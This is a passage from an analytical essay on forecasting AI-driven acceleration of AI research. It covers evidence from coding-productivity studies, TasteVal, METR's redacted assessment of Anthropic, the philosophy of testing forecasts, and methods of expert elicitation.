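Two studies from 2026 looked at output in ordinary workplaces instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. According to MIT Sloan's account of the other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

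The second result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument that each stage between invention and everyday use has its own speed limits. It also fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast that coding 100 times faster would speed up AI research only about fivefold. Both sides predicted that results would increase less than code output, so the finding should do little to widen or narrow their disagreement.

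It does show that they would need to agree on how much of a researcher's time coding took before AI. Kwa assumes it took half, which is a guess based on asking people what they find reasonable. Under that assumption, Kwa's formula implies that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code made its researchers 2.8 times as productive. For software releases, the formula turns 2.8 times as much coding into 1.3 times as many releases if coding makes up about a quarter of the work. If coding were also a quarter of AI research, Anthropic's researchers would be only 1.7 times as productive. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI would make the estimate much firmer.

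### Can models choose good experiments?

Faster coding matters less if people still have to decide what to try. In June 2026 Favaro and Clark wrote that Claude was still far behind skilled people at choosing goals, and several experiments have since tested parts of this ability.

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test measured the model's research decisions rather than its coding. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests they matched the best human attempts around mid-2026.

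Agents do much worse when they have to produce work that experts consider valuable. In one task from the November METR update, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues' test of open-ended research and Owen and Bye's experiment on discovering a training method had already shown similar weaknesses.

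Chan and colleagues treat results of the first kind as signs that AI is improving rapidly at AI research. They cite tests in which models were better than people, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work or which next steps were worth taking. They concede that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. He and his colleagues had already written about the "growing chasm" ten days before METR published its update.

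The two sets of results are compatible because "research taste" covers several skills. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and a definition of progress, and the model has to find an efficient way to make that progress. A researcher designing an evaluation also has to decide which problem is worth solving. Many of Field and colleagues' interviewees had expected ideas to be the harder part to automate. That forecast still looks reasonable, but choosing the next experiment, which once seemed part of coming up with ideas, now looks more like part of carrying them out.

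Epoch AI found a similar divide in benchmark trends. Three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by trial and error. The fourth hadn't clearly accelerated, though it had too little early data to detect a change reliably. Neither side has a good measurement of how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

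### METR's look inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR had access to internal Anthropic data that could provide more direct evidence about acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI usage and the computing power used for training. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves.

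METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team shared this view, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised them.

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint about missing scales therefore matters in practice here, because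 the choice of scale can change the estimate from a near-tripling of the pace to almost no change.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.77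 that Kwa calculated from code output four months earlier, although the two estimates use different baselines and both depend on rough guesses.

Staff impressions were again much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Even if that was true of individual tasks, the company's measured progress had only about doubled.

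People who expect acceleration thought the assessment was important, but it surprised some more than others. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that if the acceleration compounded, simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, changed his views only slightly because he had already expected something similar. He pointed out that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

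Naam read the same assessment and accepted that AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic, but complained that the company had removed the most compelling evidence. In the Asterisk essay, both camps had predicted that automation would not dramatically speed up total progress before strong AGI. The essay put no number on "dramatically", so a doubling may or may not contradict the prediction. Anthropic's policy uses the word "dramatic" for a doubling, but Narayanan and Kapoor never agreed to that definition.

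Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress before or after it. Internal scores from unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend because they fit a sustained acceleration better. Outsiders normally don't get this kind of evidence.

### What outsiders can learn from redacted evidence

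Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

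Outsiders therefore know METR's verdict but not most of the reasons for it. The verdict is still evidence, because METR has a record of publishing results that disappoint both camps and took no payment from Anthropic. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely METR would be to reach the same verdict if progress weren't accelerating. Readers can judge that only from METR's competence and independence, not from the data.

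The missing details matter most to people with different background assumptions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. If Alice and Bob could see this evidence, they could each interpret it using their own view of how research works and see whether they still disagreed. Since they can't, they have to either accept METR's assumptions along with its estimate or set the estimate aside.

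According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. The economists' models depend most on these quantities. A published rate of software progress at Anthropic could have narrowed the tenfold range that makes Tadepalli's results so uncertain. Details of the bottlenecks would have been direct evidence of whether the remaining work resembles the work that AI has already taken over. Without this material, it is almost impossible for outsiders to test METR's important finding that nothing obvious stands in the way over the next year.

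The redactions are weak evidence at best that the acceleration is real, because Anthropic would want to hide methods that failed as well as those that worked. Competitors could save money by avoiding its failures. METR disclosed further limits on its independence: it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from the company.

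A case from August shows how a summary can affect the way readers interpret an estimate. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described it as more likely too high than too low, and said the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have pictured a much smaller speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

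Anthropic sets this threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra explains that the company counts the threshold as met when it either observes such a rate or expects one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

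This makes the announcement less informative than it sounds. Anthropic is forecasting a doubling rather than reporting one it has measured. The forecasters have seen the private data, and their forecast probably relies on much of the same evidence as METR's assessment, so anyone who counts the two as separate evidence would become too confident. The forecast still deserves some weight, but Anthropic's staff share many assumptions about how research works, which a sceptic disputes.

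### Which views have become harder to hold?

In mid-2025 a sceptic could cite a randomised trial to argue that AI didn't yet help skilled programmers and that people only imagined it did. That position is now hard to defend when applied to AI companies, because METR's second trial, the growth in code and the assessment of Anthropic would all have to be misleading in the same direction. Each has serious weaknesses, but mostly different ones. The speed-up could still be small, near the bottom of METR's range.

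The evidence also counts against some fast forecasts. AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, and staff felt 12 times faster by October, but the pace of progress had only roughly doubled. People who assumed that automating code would almost immediately set off an intelligence explosion, or who measured progress by employees' impressions, should now expect a weaker effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland's more careful forecast is still consistent with the evidence, because it allowed for research speeding up much less than coding.

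*TasteVal* also narrows the plateau side's options, because it is no longer safe to claim that people will remain better than AI at choosing experiments, at least when the goal is clear. Someone who expects a lasting human advantage now has to place it earlier in the research process, in deciding which problems matter and whether a result is worth having.

Time horizons and Anthropic's 26% figure have done much less to narrow the disagreement, because each camp can fit them into its existing account. Forecasters who expect skills to generalise see a trend approaching full automation, while those who expect messy work to be hard to automate see rapid progress on the easy part. Some of the disagreement comes from using data from different companies. Naam relies on OpenAI's and Google's records of real work, Cotra and Mowshowitz rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, and any of these companies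 could be unrepresentative. Comparable data from all three would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of company.

Forecasters who accept the same results can still disagree widely about what happens next. When the economist Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo three weeks after METR's assessment, they agreed on more than their host had expected (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). But Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. A doubled pace is compatible with both forecasts, because it could be an early stage of compounding acceleration or a one-time gain from automating the easier work.

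## Why is this forecast so hard to test before the event?

By the end of 2028, either Kokotajlo's forecast of more than 50% or Erdil's of about 20% will look better, but a single outcome can't show who judged the evidence better. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to pool many forecasts and check, for example, whether generals win about 70% of the battles in which they gave themselves a 70% chance.

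An intelligence explosion can happen at most once, so forecasts of it can't be tested over many similar events. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability for one before 2029 is exactly 50% and Erdil's is 20%. If it happens by then, someone who began by trusting the two forecasts equally should be 71% confident that Kokotajlo's is the right one, because that outcome was 2.5 times as probable on his forecast as on Erdil's. If it doesn't, they should be 62% confident in Erdil's, because that outcome was 1.6 times as probable on his. Ten independent events with the same pair of forecasts would favour the 50% forecast by odds of about 9 to 1 if five of them happened.

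Chance is only part of the difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people do, may depend less on chance than a sports result does. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough might know beforehand whether AGI is within easy reach. If the same is true of an intelligence explosion, people could judge forecasts by a good enough theory of AI research instead of a track record. Economists don't have such a theory yet, since they still can't tell whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computers.

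### No agreed comparison and no agreed finish line

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. For AI self-improvement, they disagree about which past events are similar. Toner and colleagues report that some people see the use of AI in research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to replacing machine code with modern programming languages, or paper with spreadsheets.

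Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula, shows how much this choice matters. If something has happened *s* times in *n* earlier cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose a forecaster counts twenty earlier research tools, none of which set off runaway progress. The rule gives 1/22, or about 5%. Another forecaster thinks the only relevant cases are machines that can do a researcher's whole job. There haven't been any, so the rule gives 1/2. This calculation is too crude to rely on, but the gap between the two answers is wider than the one between Erdil and Kokotajlo, and it comes entirely from the forecasters' different views of what AI resembles.

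Forecasters also need to agree on what would count as the event. Toner and colleagues' definition of AI research automation doesn't separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one. It suits a general discussion, but nobody could use it to settle whether AI research was 90% automated by a given date. "Years of progress in months" is also vague. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a year's progress takes six months. At four times the old pace it would take three, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was an explosion.

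A stricter definition makes a forecast easier to score but may leave out what people care about. Everyone can agree on whether a model has reached a benchmark score, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still deny that the score shows the model can replace an engineer. The dispute would therefore continue after the forecast was scored.

### Growth curves that start alike

Even if everyone agreed on a definition and a measure, early data might not show whether progress was accelerating, steady or slowing. In Chan and colleagues' example of accelerating progress, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so two doublings take 7.9 months. With the same first doubling, two doublings would take 9 months if progress was steady and 10 if each doubling took 1.23 times as long as the last.

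An observer would see these levels of software quality, as multiples of the starting level:

| Months since the start | Accelerating | Steady | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 13 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 54 | 10 | 6.7 |

After six months the highest figure is only 8% above the lowest. Measuring too high by the same factor every time wouldn't affect the growth rate, but errors that vary from one measurement to the next are more serious. To detect the acceleration after two doublings, an observer has to notice that the second took 1.1 months less than the first. That comparison depends on the dates of the start, the end of the first doubling and the end of the second. If each date has an independent error of about a month, the typical error in the comparison is √6 months, or about 2.4, because the middle date affects both intervals. This is more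 than twice the difference the observer is trying to detect.

Real measurements are no better than this. METR's alternative estimates of the change in pace at Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

The curves eventually separate. Six doublings take about 15 months if progress is accelerating, 27 if it is steady and 48 if it is slowing. But by the sixth doubling, the accelerating software is doubling about every five weeks. In less than five months, its lead over the steady curve grows from only three months at the third doubling to a year at the sixth. People who waited for unmistakable evidence would therefore have little time left to act on it.

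Forecasters faced a milder version of this problem in early 2025. AI progress seemed to have sped up during 2024, but Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, and progress then followed the faster trend. Splitting the difference is a reasonable way to limit the error, but the forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues.

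### Evidence about the hardest work comes last

Toner and colleagues rank four kinds of AI research work roughly from easiest to hardest to automate: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership, which includes setting the direction of research. Full automation requires AI to do all four, and they warn that there may be little data on the harder kinds until shortly before that happens.

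When they published in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. *TasteVal* has since tested part of coming up with ideas, but good tests of strategy remain hard to build. A realistic one would need a research organisation's code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep most of this material secret, and whatever is public may already be in models' training data. Judging the result is also difficult, because a research strategy can take months to succeed or fail.

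As a partial workaround, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next. But four rungs provide only three intervals, and the last interval is the one forecasters want to predict. To extend the pattern upwards, forecasters must also assume that the top rung is about as far from the third as the third is from the second. People who think that setting a research direction is a different kind of work reject that assumption.

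A company could also reach higher levels of AI self-improvement without outsiders knowing. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company.

### When a prediction fails, which belief is wrong?

Physicists have long had a similar problem with testing their theories. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist has to rely on other assumptions, including theories about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions or the hypothesis itself is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

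Duhem's example is the physicist F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that the vibrations of polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce dark and bright bands. The bands didn't appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could still be true if brightness measured potential energy instead.

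Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. A forecaster might believe that AI will soon take over research, and so predict that research will speed up once models reach a certain score. Her prediction also assumes that the score measures research ability. If models reach the score and research doesn't speed up, she can give up either her belief about AI or her assumption about the benchmark. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from its symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

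Duhem thought such disputes could end. In the early nineteenth century, Jean-Baptiste Biot kept correcting the theory that light consists of particles, while Augustin Fresnel produced new experiments in favour of waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, Biot gave up. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that fitted even this result, so he attributed Biot's surrender to "good sense" rather than logic. He admitted that good sense is vague and doesn't reach everyone at the same time, and he warned that vanity makes people too indulgent towards their own system.

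Foucault's experiment was persuasive because the existing versions of the two theories predicted opposite results. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for an equivalent at the CSET workshop but couldn't find one for the near future.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to be more precise about when people should stop defending a theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he judged a series of theories together, which he called a research programme. Its supporters share a "hard core" of central claims and build a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it. When a prediction fails, they change the assumptions and keep the central claims.

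Lakatos thought this was often the right thing to do. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. The shift was too small for astronomers' instruments to detect until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, but they were right to keep the theory. Astronomers also kept Newton's mechanics for decades even though Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. Here the hard core was wrong, and Einstein's theory replaced it, but Lakatos still thought they had been right to wait for something better.

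In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos accepts a changed theory only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts. He calls a research programme progressive if its successive versions make surprising predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if its new predictions fail, or if its supporters only explain events afterwards. Newton's theory was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. Lakatos considered Marxism degenerating. It predicted that workers would become poorer and that revolution would come first to the most industrialised society. Both predictions failed, and its defenders explained the failures with assumptions "cooked up after the event".

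Each side of the AI dispute has a hard core and a protective belt. The plateau side's core is that some essential research work will remain beyond AI for a long time, and its belt includes claims about which work that is. After *TasteVal*, someone who had expected people to stay better at choosing experiments might say that the lasting human advantage is in deciding which problems matter. For Lakatos, this change is legitimate if it comes with a new prediction, such as a kind of decision that AI will still make badly in two years. If the supposed advantage moved again after every AI success, without any new prediction, the programme would be degenerating. The acceleration side's programme would be degenerating too if it kept postponing the explosion without saying what should happen in the meantime.

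Lakatos's standard is hard for either camp to meet because a prediction counts as novel only if the rival camp doesn't also make it. Since the camps' near-term forecasts largely overlap, most of their correct predictions don't count in favour of either. The standard can help an observer judge which camp is currently doing better, but it sets no deadline for the losing camp to give up. A degenerating programme can recover, as neural networks did after AI researchers had neglected them for decades.

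### "Almost right" and "wrong only on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when their forecasts fail. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions in tournaments between 1984 and 2003 for the research behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They often did barely better than chance. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple algorithms did better than the experts, but non-experts did worse.

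Tetlock used Bayes' rule to check whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have when their predictions failed. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, he also catalogued their excuses, which he called belief-system defences. Some experts said that what they predicted had nearly happened. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, or had been unlucky.

Any of these excuses can be true, and Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster who makes one honestly should still change her forecast. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, 25% to one later and 25% to none ever. If none has happened by 1 January 2029, she can fairly say that it may only be late. But the first possibility is now ruled out and the other two are equally likely, so her probability that an explosion will ever happen should fall from 75% to 50%. If she still says 75%, she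 is using the timing excuse to ignore the evidence. The same applies to someone who forecast a plateau by 2028, sees progress continue, and remains just as sure that it is about to stop.

Wide forecasts make the timing excuse more reasonable and harder to challenge. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to some time after 2100. That range may honestly reflect how little anyone knows, but no arrival date within it would show that they were wrong.

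Tetlock also found that experts tended to state probabilities as if their own view of the world were certainly correct. A forecaster who is 70% confident in the acceleration view might think a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving next year if that view is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Her forecast should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. If she announces 90%, she has ignored the chance that the other camp is right, and if the milestone doesn't arrive, its absence will seem to need more explaining than it does.

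In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock studied how experts reacted when conditional forecasts succeeded or failed. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. When such a forecast fails, the expert can also argue that the condition was never really met. For example, if someone predicts that research will go five times faster once AI has automated coding, and research doesn't speed up that much, she can say that some of the coding still needed people.

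### Does skill on short questions carry over?

If forecasts about AI self-improvement are so hard to test, we might instead trust people who have done well on smaller forecasts. The best known are superforecasters, generalists who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Tournament questions usually close within months, so these forecasters get regular feedback. But Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters have "an imperfect fit for long-term questions".

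De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasting agents have become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks how quickly this success fades as the questions become less ordinary.

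About a year before Scott Alexander wrote about AI forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* had already criticized him in July for being too ready to extrapolate the progress of forecasting bots.

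Conditional questions are also slow to produce a track record, because they can be scored only if their conditions come true. If a forecaster answers twenty questions whose conditions each have a 10% chance of being met, only about two will ever be scored.

A correct conditional forecast also may not reveal a cause. Alexander asks, for example, whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win, even if electing them does no damage. Similarly, suppose someone asks whether AI progress will be very rapid in 2029 if companies have automated their research by 2028. A yes might mean that automation speeds up progress, or only that early automation is most likely if faster chips and larger budgets are already speeding up progress. The two camps disagree about whether automation speeds up progress.

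The institute plans to study this difference with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay from there many times. They can see the effect of that change and compare it with what AI systems forecast. Alexander thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in the real world. Nobody has shown that they are, and researchers can't replay AI research to find out.

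Even ordinary questions are harder to forecast when they concern AI itself. Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but had given this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Some experts told Alexander that there was no anomaly to explain. One reason to be cautious about the pattern is that a single unexpected improvement in training could have caused many of the misses.

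More importantly, someone can do well on short-term questions without knowing anything about acceleration. Suppose a forecaster extends the steady curve in the table above while progress is accelerating. After six months her forecast is only 5% too low, and she would probably rank near the top of any tournament. Her forecast is half the true level after a year and less than a fifth of it after 15 months. Her early scores were good because the acceleration had barely affected the answers yet.

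A few people have forecast well over longer periods. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of the scenario's technical forecasts held up, including that chatbots would write out their reasoning and that AI assistants would become common by 2026. The scenario's political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. For example, AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo had feared, and the internet didn't split into separate ideological versions.

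This is better evidence than a good score on questions that close in three months, because it covers five years and includes developments that few people expected. But people remember the scenario partly because it succeeded, so luck may have played a part. Its success also supports trusting Kokotajlo more on some subjects than on others. Nardo thinks the technical successes came mainly from taking steady trends seriously and extending them, even when the results sounded like science fiction. That method should help predict when AI can do a given research task. It is less useful for predicting whether progress will then depart from its trend, and least useful for predicting how governments will respond.

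Another approach is to look for short-term questions that bear on the long-term one. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to test "conditional trees", a method for finding questions whose answers would inform forecasts about the risks of advanced AI. Before the answer to such a question is known, a forecaster says how each possible answer would change her long-term probability. This commits her to revising her forecast accordingly, but her accuracy on the short-term question still doesn't prove that the long-term forecast is right.

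## How does the way experts are questioned affect how far apart they seem?

Conditional trees are one kind of expert elicitation, a term for any structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. Some procedures show where experts disagree, while others combine their opinions into one. Someone who sees only the final figure may not know whether the experts agreed, whether an analyst averaged their answers, or whether they all understood the question the same way.

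### Four ways to question a panel

*We're only in it for the knowledge?*, an account of expert elicitation in environmental health, describes the Delphi method as one of the first formal procedures for questioning experts. A coordinator sends experts a questionnaire, which they answer anonymously. Everyone then receives a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range of the middle half, along with the reasons people gave. The experts answer again, often for two or three more rounds. Their answers tend to move closer together, and the coordinator usually reports the final median. Anonymity makes it harder for one famous expert to dominate. But an expert may move towards the median because of a good argument or because she doesn't want to be the odd one out, and the coordinator can't tell which from the numbers alone.

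In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts read the same file of evidence, and each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles for the unknown quantity. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts explain why theirs differ. They then agree on a single distribution, which should describe what a rational, impartial observer might believe after listening to the discussion. It doesn't have to match any expert's own opinion, so only the records of the private answers show how far apart the experts originally were.

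The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", also starts with private estimates followed by a discussion. Experts are meant to use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but they don't have to reach a consensus. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these, usually with equal weights. The average hides any disagreement that remains after the discussion, but the spread of the second estimates shows it.

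Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, they give a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the truth. On twenty test questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside an expert's ranges. If ten do, the expert gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight. The analyst then takes a weighted average of their answers to the real questions.

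Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that this model helped guide decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* describes another example, a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease that spread 74 experts over 134 panels. Although the model produces a single answer, Cooke (2007) says agreement should not be the goal, because "the process by which experts come to agree is the scientific method itself".

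The model would probably give the two sides of the AI dispute similar weights, so its result would be close to a simple average. The natural test questions are short-term forecasts about AI, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on these as people who expected it later.

It isn't clear which procedure is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method. Discussion doesn't necessarily make people more confident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that working in groups made experts less certain.

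### When the average represents nobody

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, explains when the technique is useful. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides based partly on that paper, he advises against combining experts' answers in most cases. If the experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement.

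An average of experts' forecasts can hide growing disagreement. After a single finding, Alice's probability of a sharp acceleration rose from 0.6 to 0.72, while Bob's fell from 0.1 to 0.045. The gap between them grew from 50 percentage points to 67.5, but their average rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. Anyone who followed only the average would conclude that the finding hardly mattered.

Morgan objects most strongly to combining experts' answers before they go into a non-linear model, where equal changes to an input can have very unequal effects. Chan and colleagues' growth equation is such a model. In the earlier example, nine doublings of software quality took 17 months with an *r* of 1.39 and 107 months with an *r* of 0.7. Averaging the exponents behind these two cases gives an *r* of about 1.04, and nine doublings then take 36 months. Neither expert believes that figure, and it is well below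 the average of their two forecasts, which is 62 months.

Morgan also warns that knowing a lot about a subject doesn't always help people predict it. He becomes more doubtful about predictive expertise as questions move from well-tested science towards human behaviour. Forecasts of AI self-improvement involve both, because they depend on how hard the research is and on what companies and governments decide to do.

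He also warns about words such as "likely". When members of a committee of scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave such words numerical meanings, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000. The CSET workshop's broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is "possible" could cover an even wider range of opinions.

Numerical estimates have problems too, because people usually give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan gives the example of a colleague estimating how long it takes to drive to the airport. The colleague first says 45 minutes at most, then remembers a trip that took 60, and settles on a maximum of 65. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, since people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. Two experts who skip this exercise may seem to contradict each other only because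 their ranges are too narrow.

### How wording moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of its kind, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. For the task question, it also compared two ways of asking for a date.

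| What the researchers had to forecast | When the combined forecast reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Every task | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |
| Every task, giving the year in which the chance reaches a stated level | about 2040 |
| Every task, giving the chance by a stated year | about 2057 |

The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined forecast put the automation of every occupation 122 years away. The two answers have differed by more than sixty years in every wave that Grace and colleagues report.

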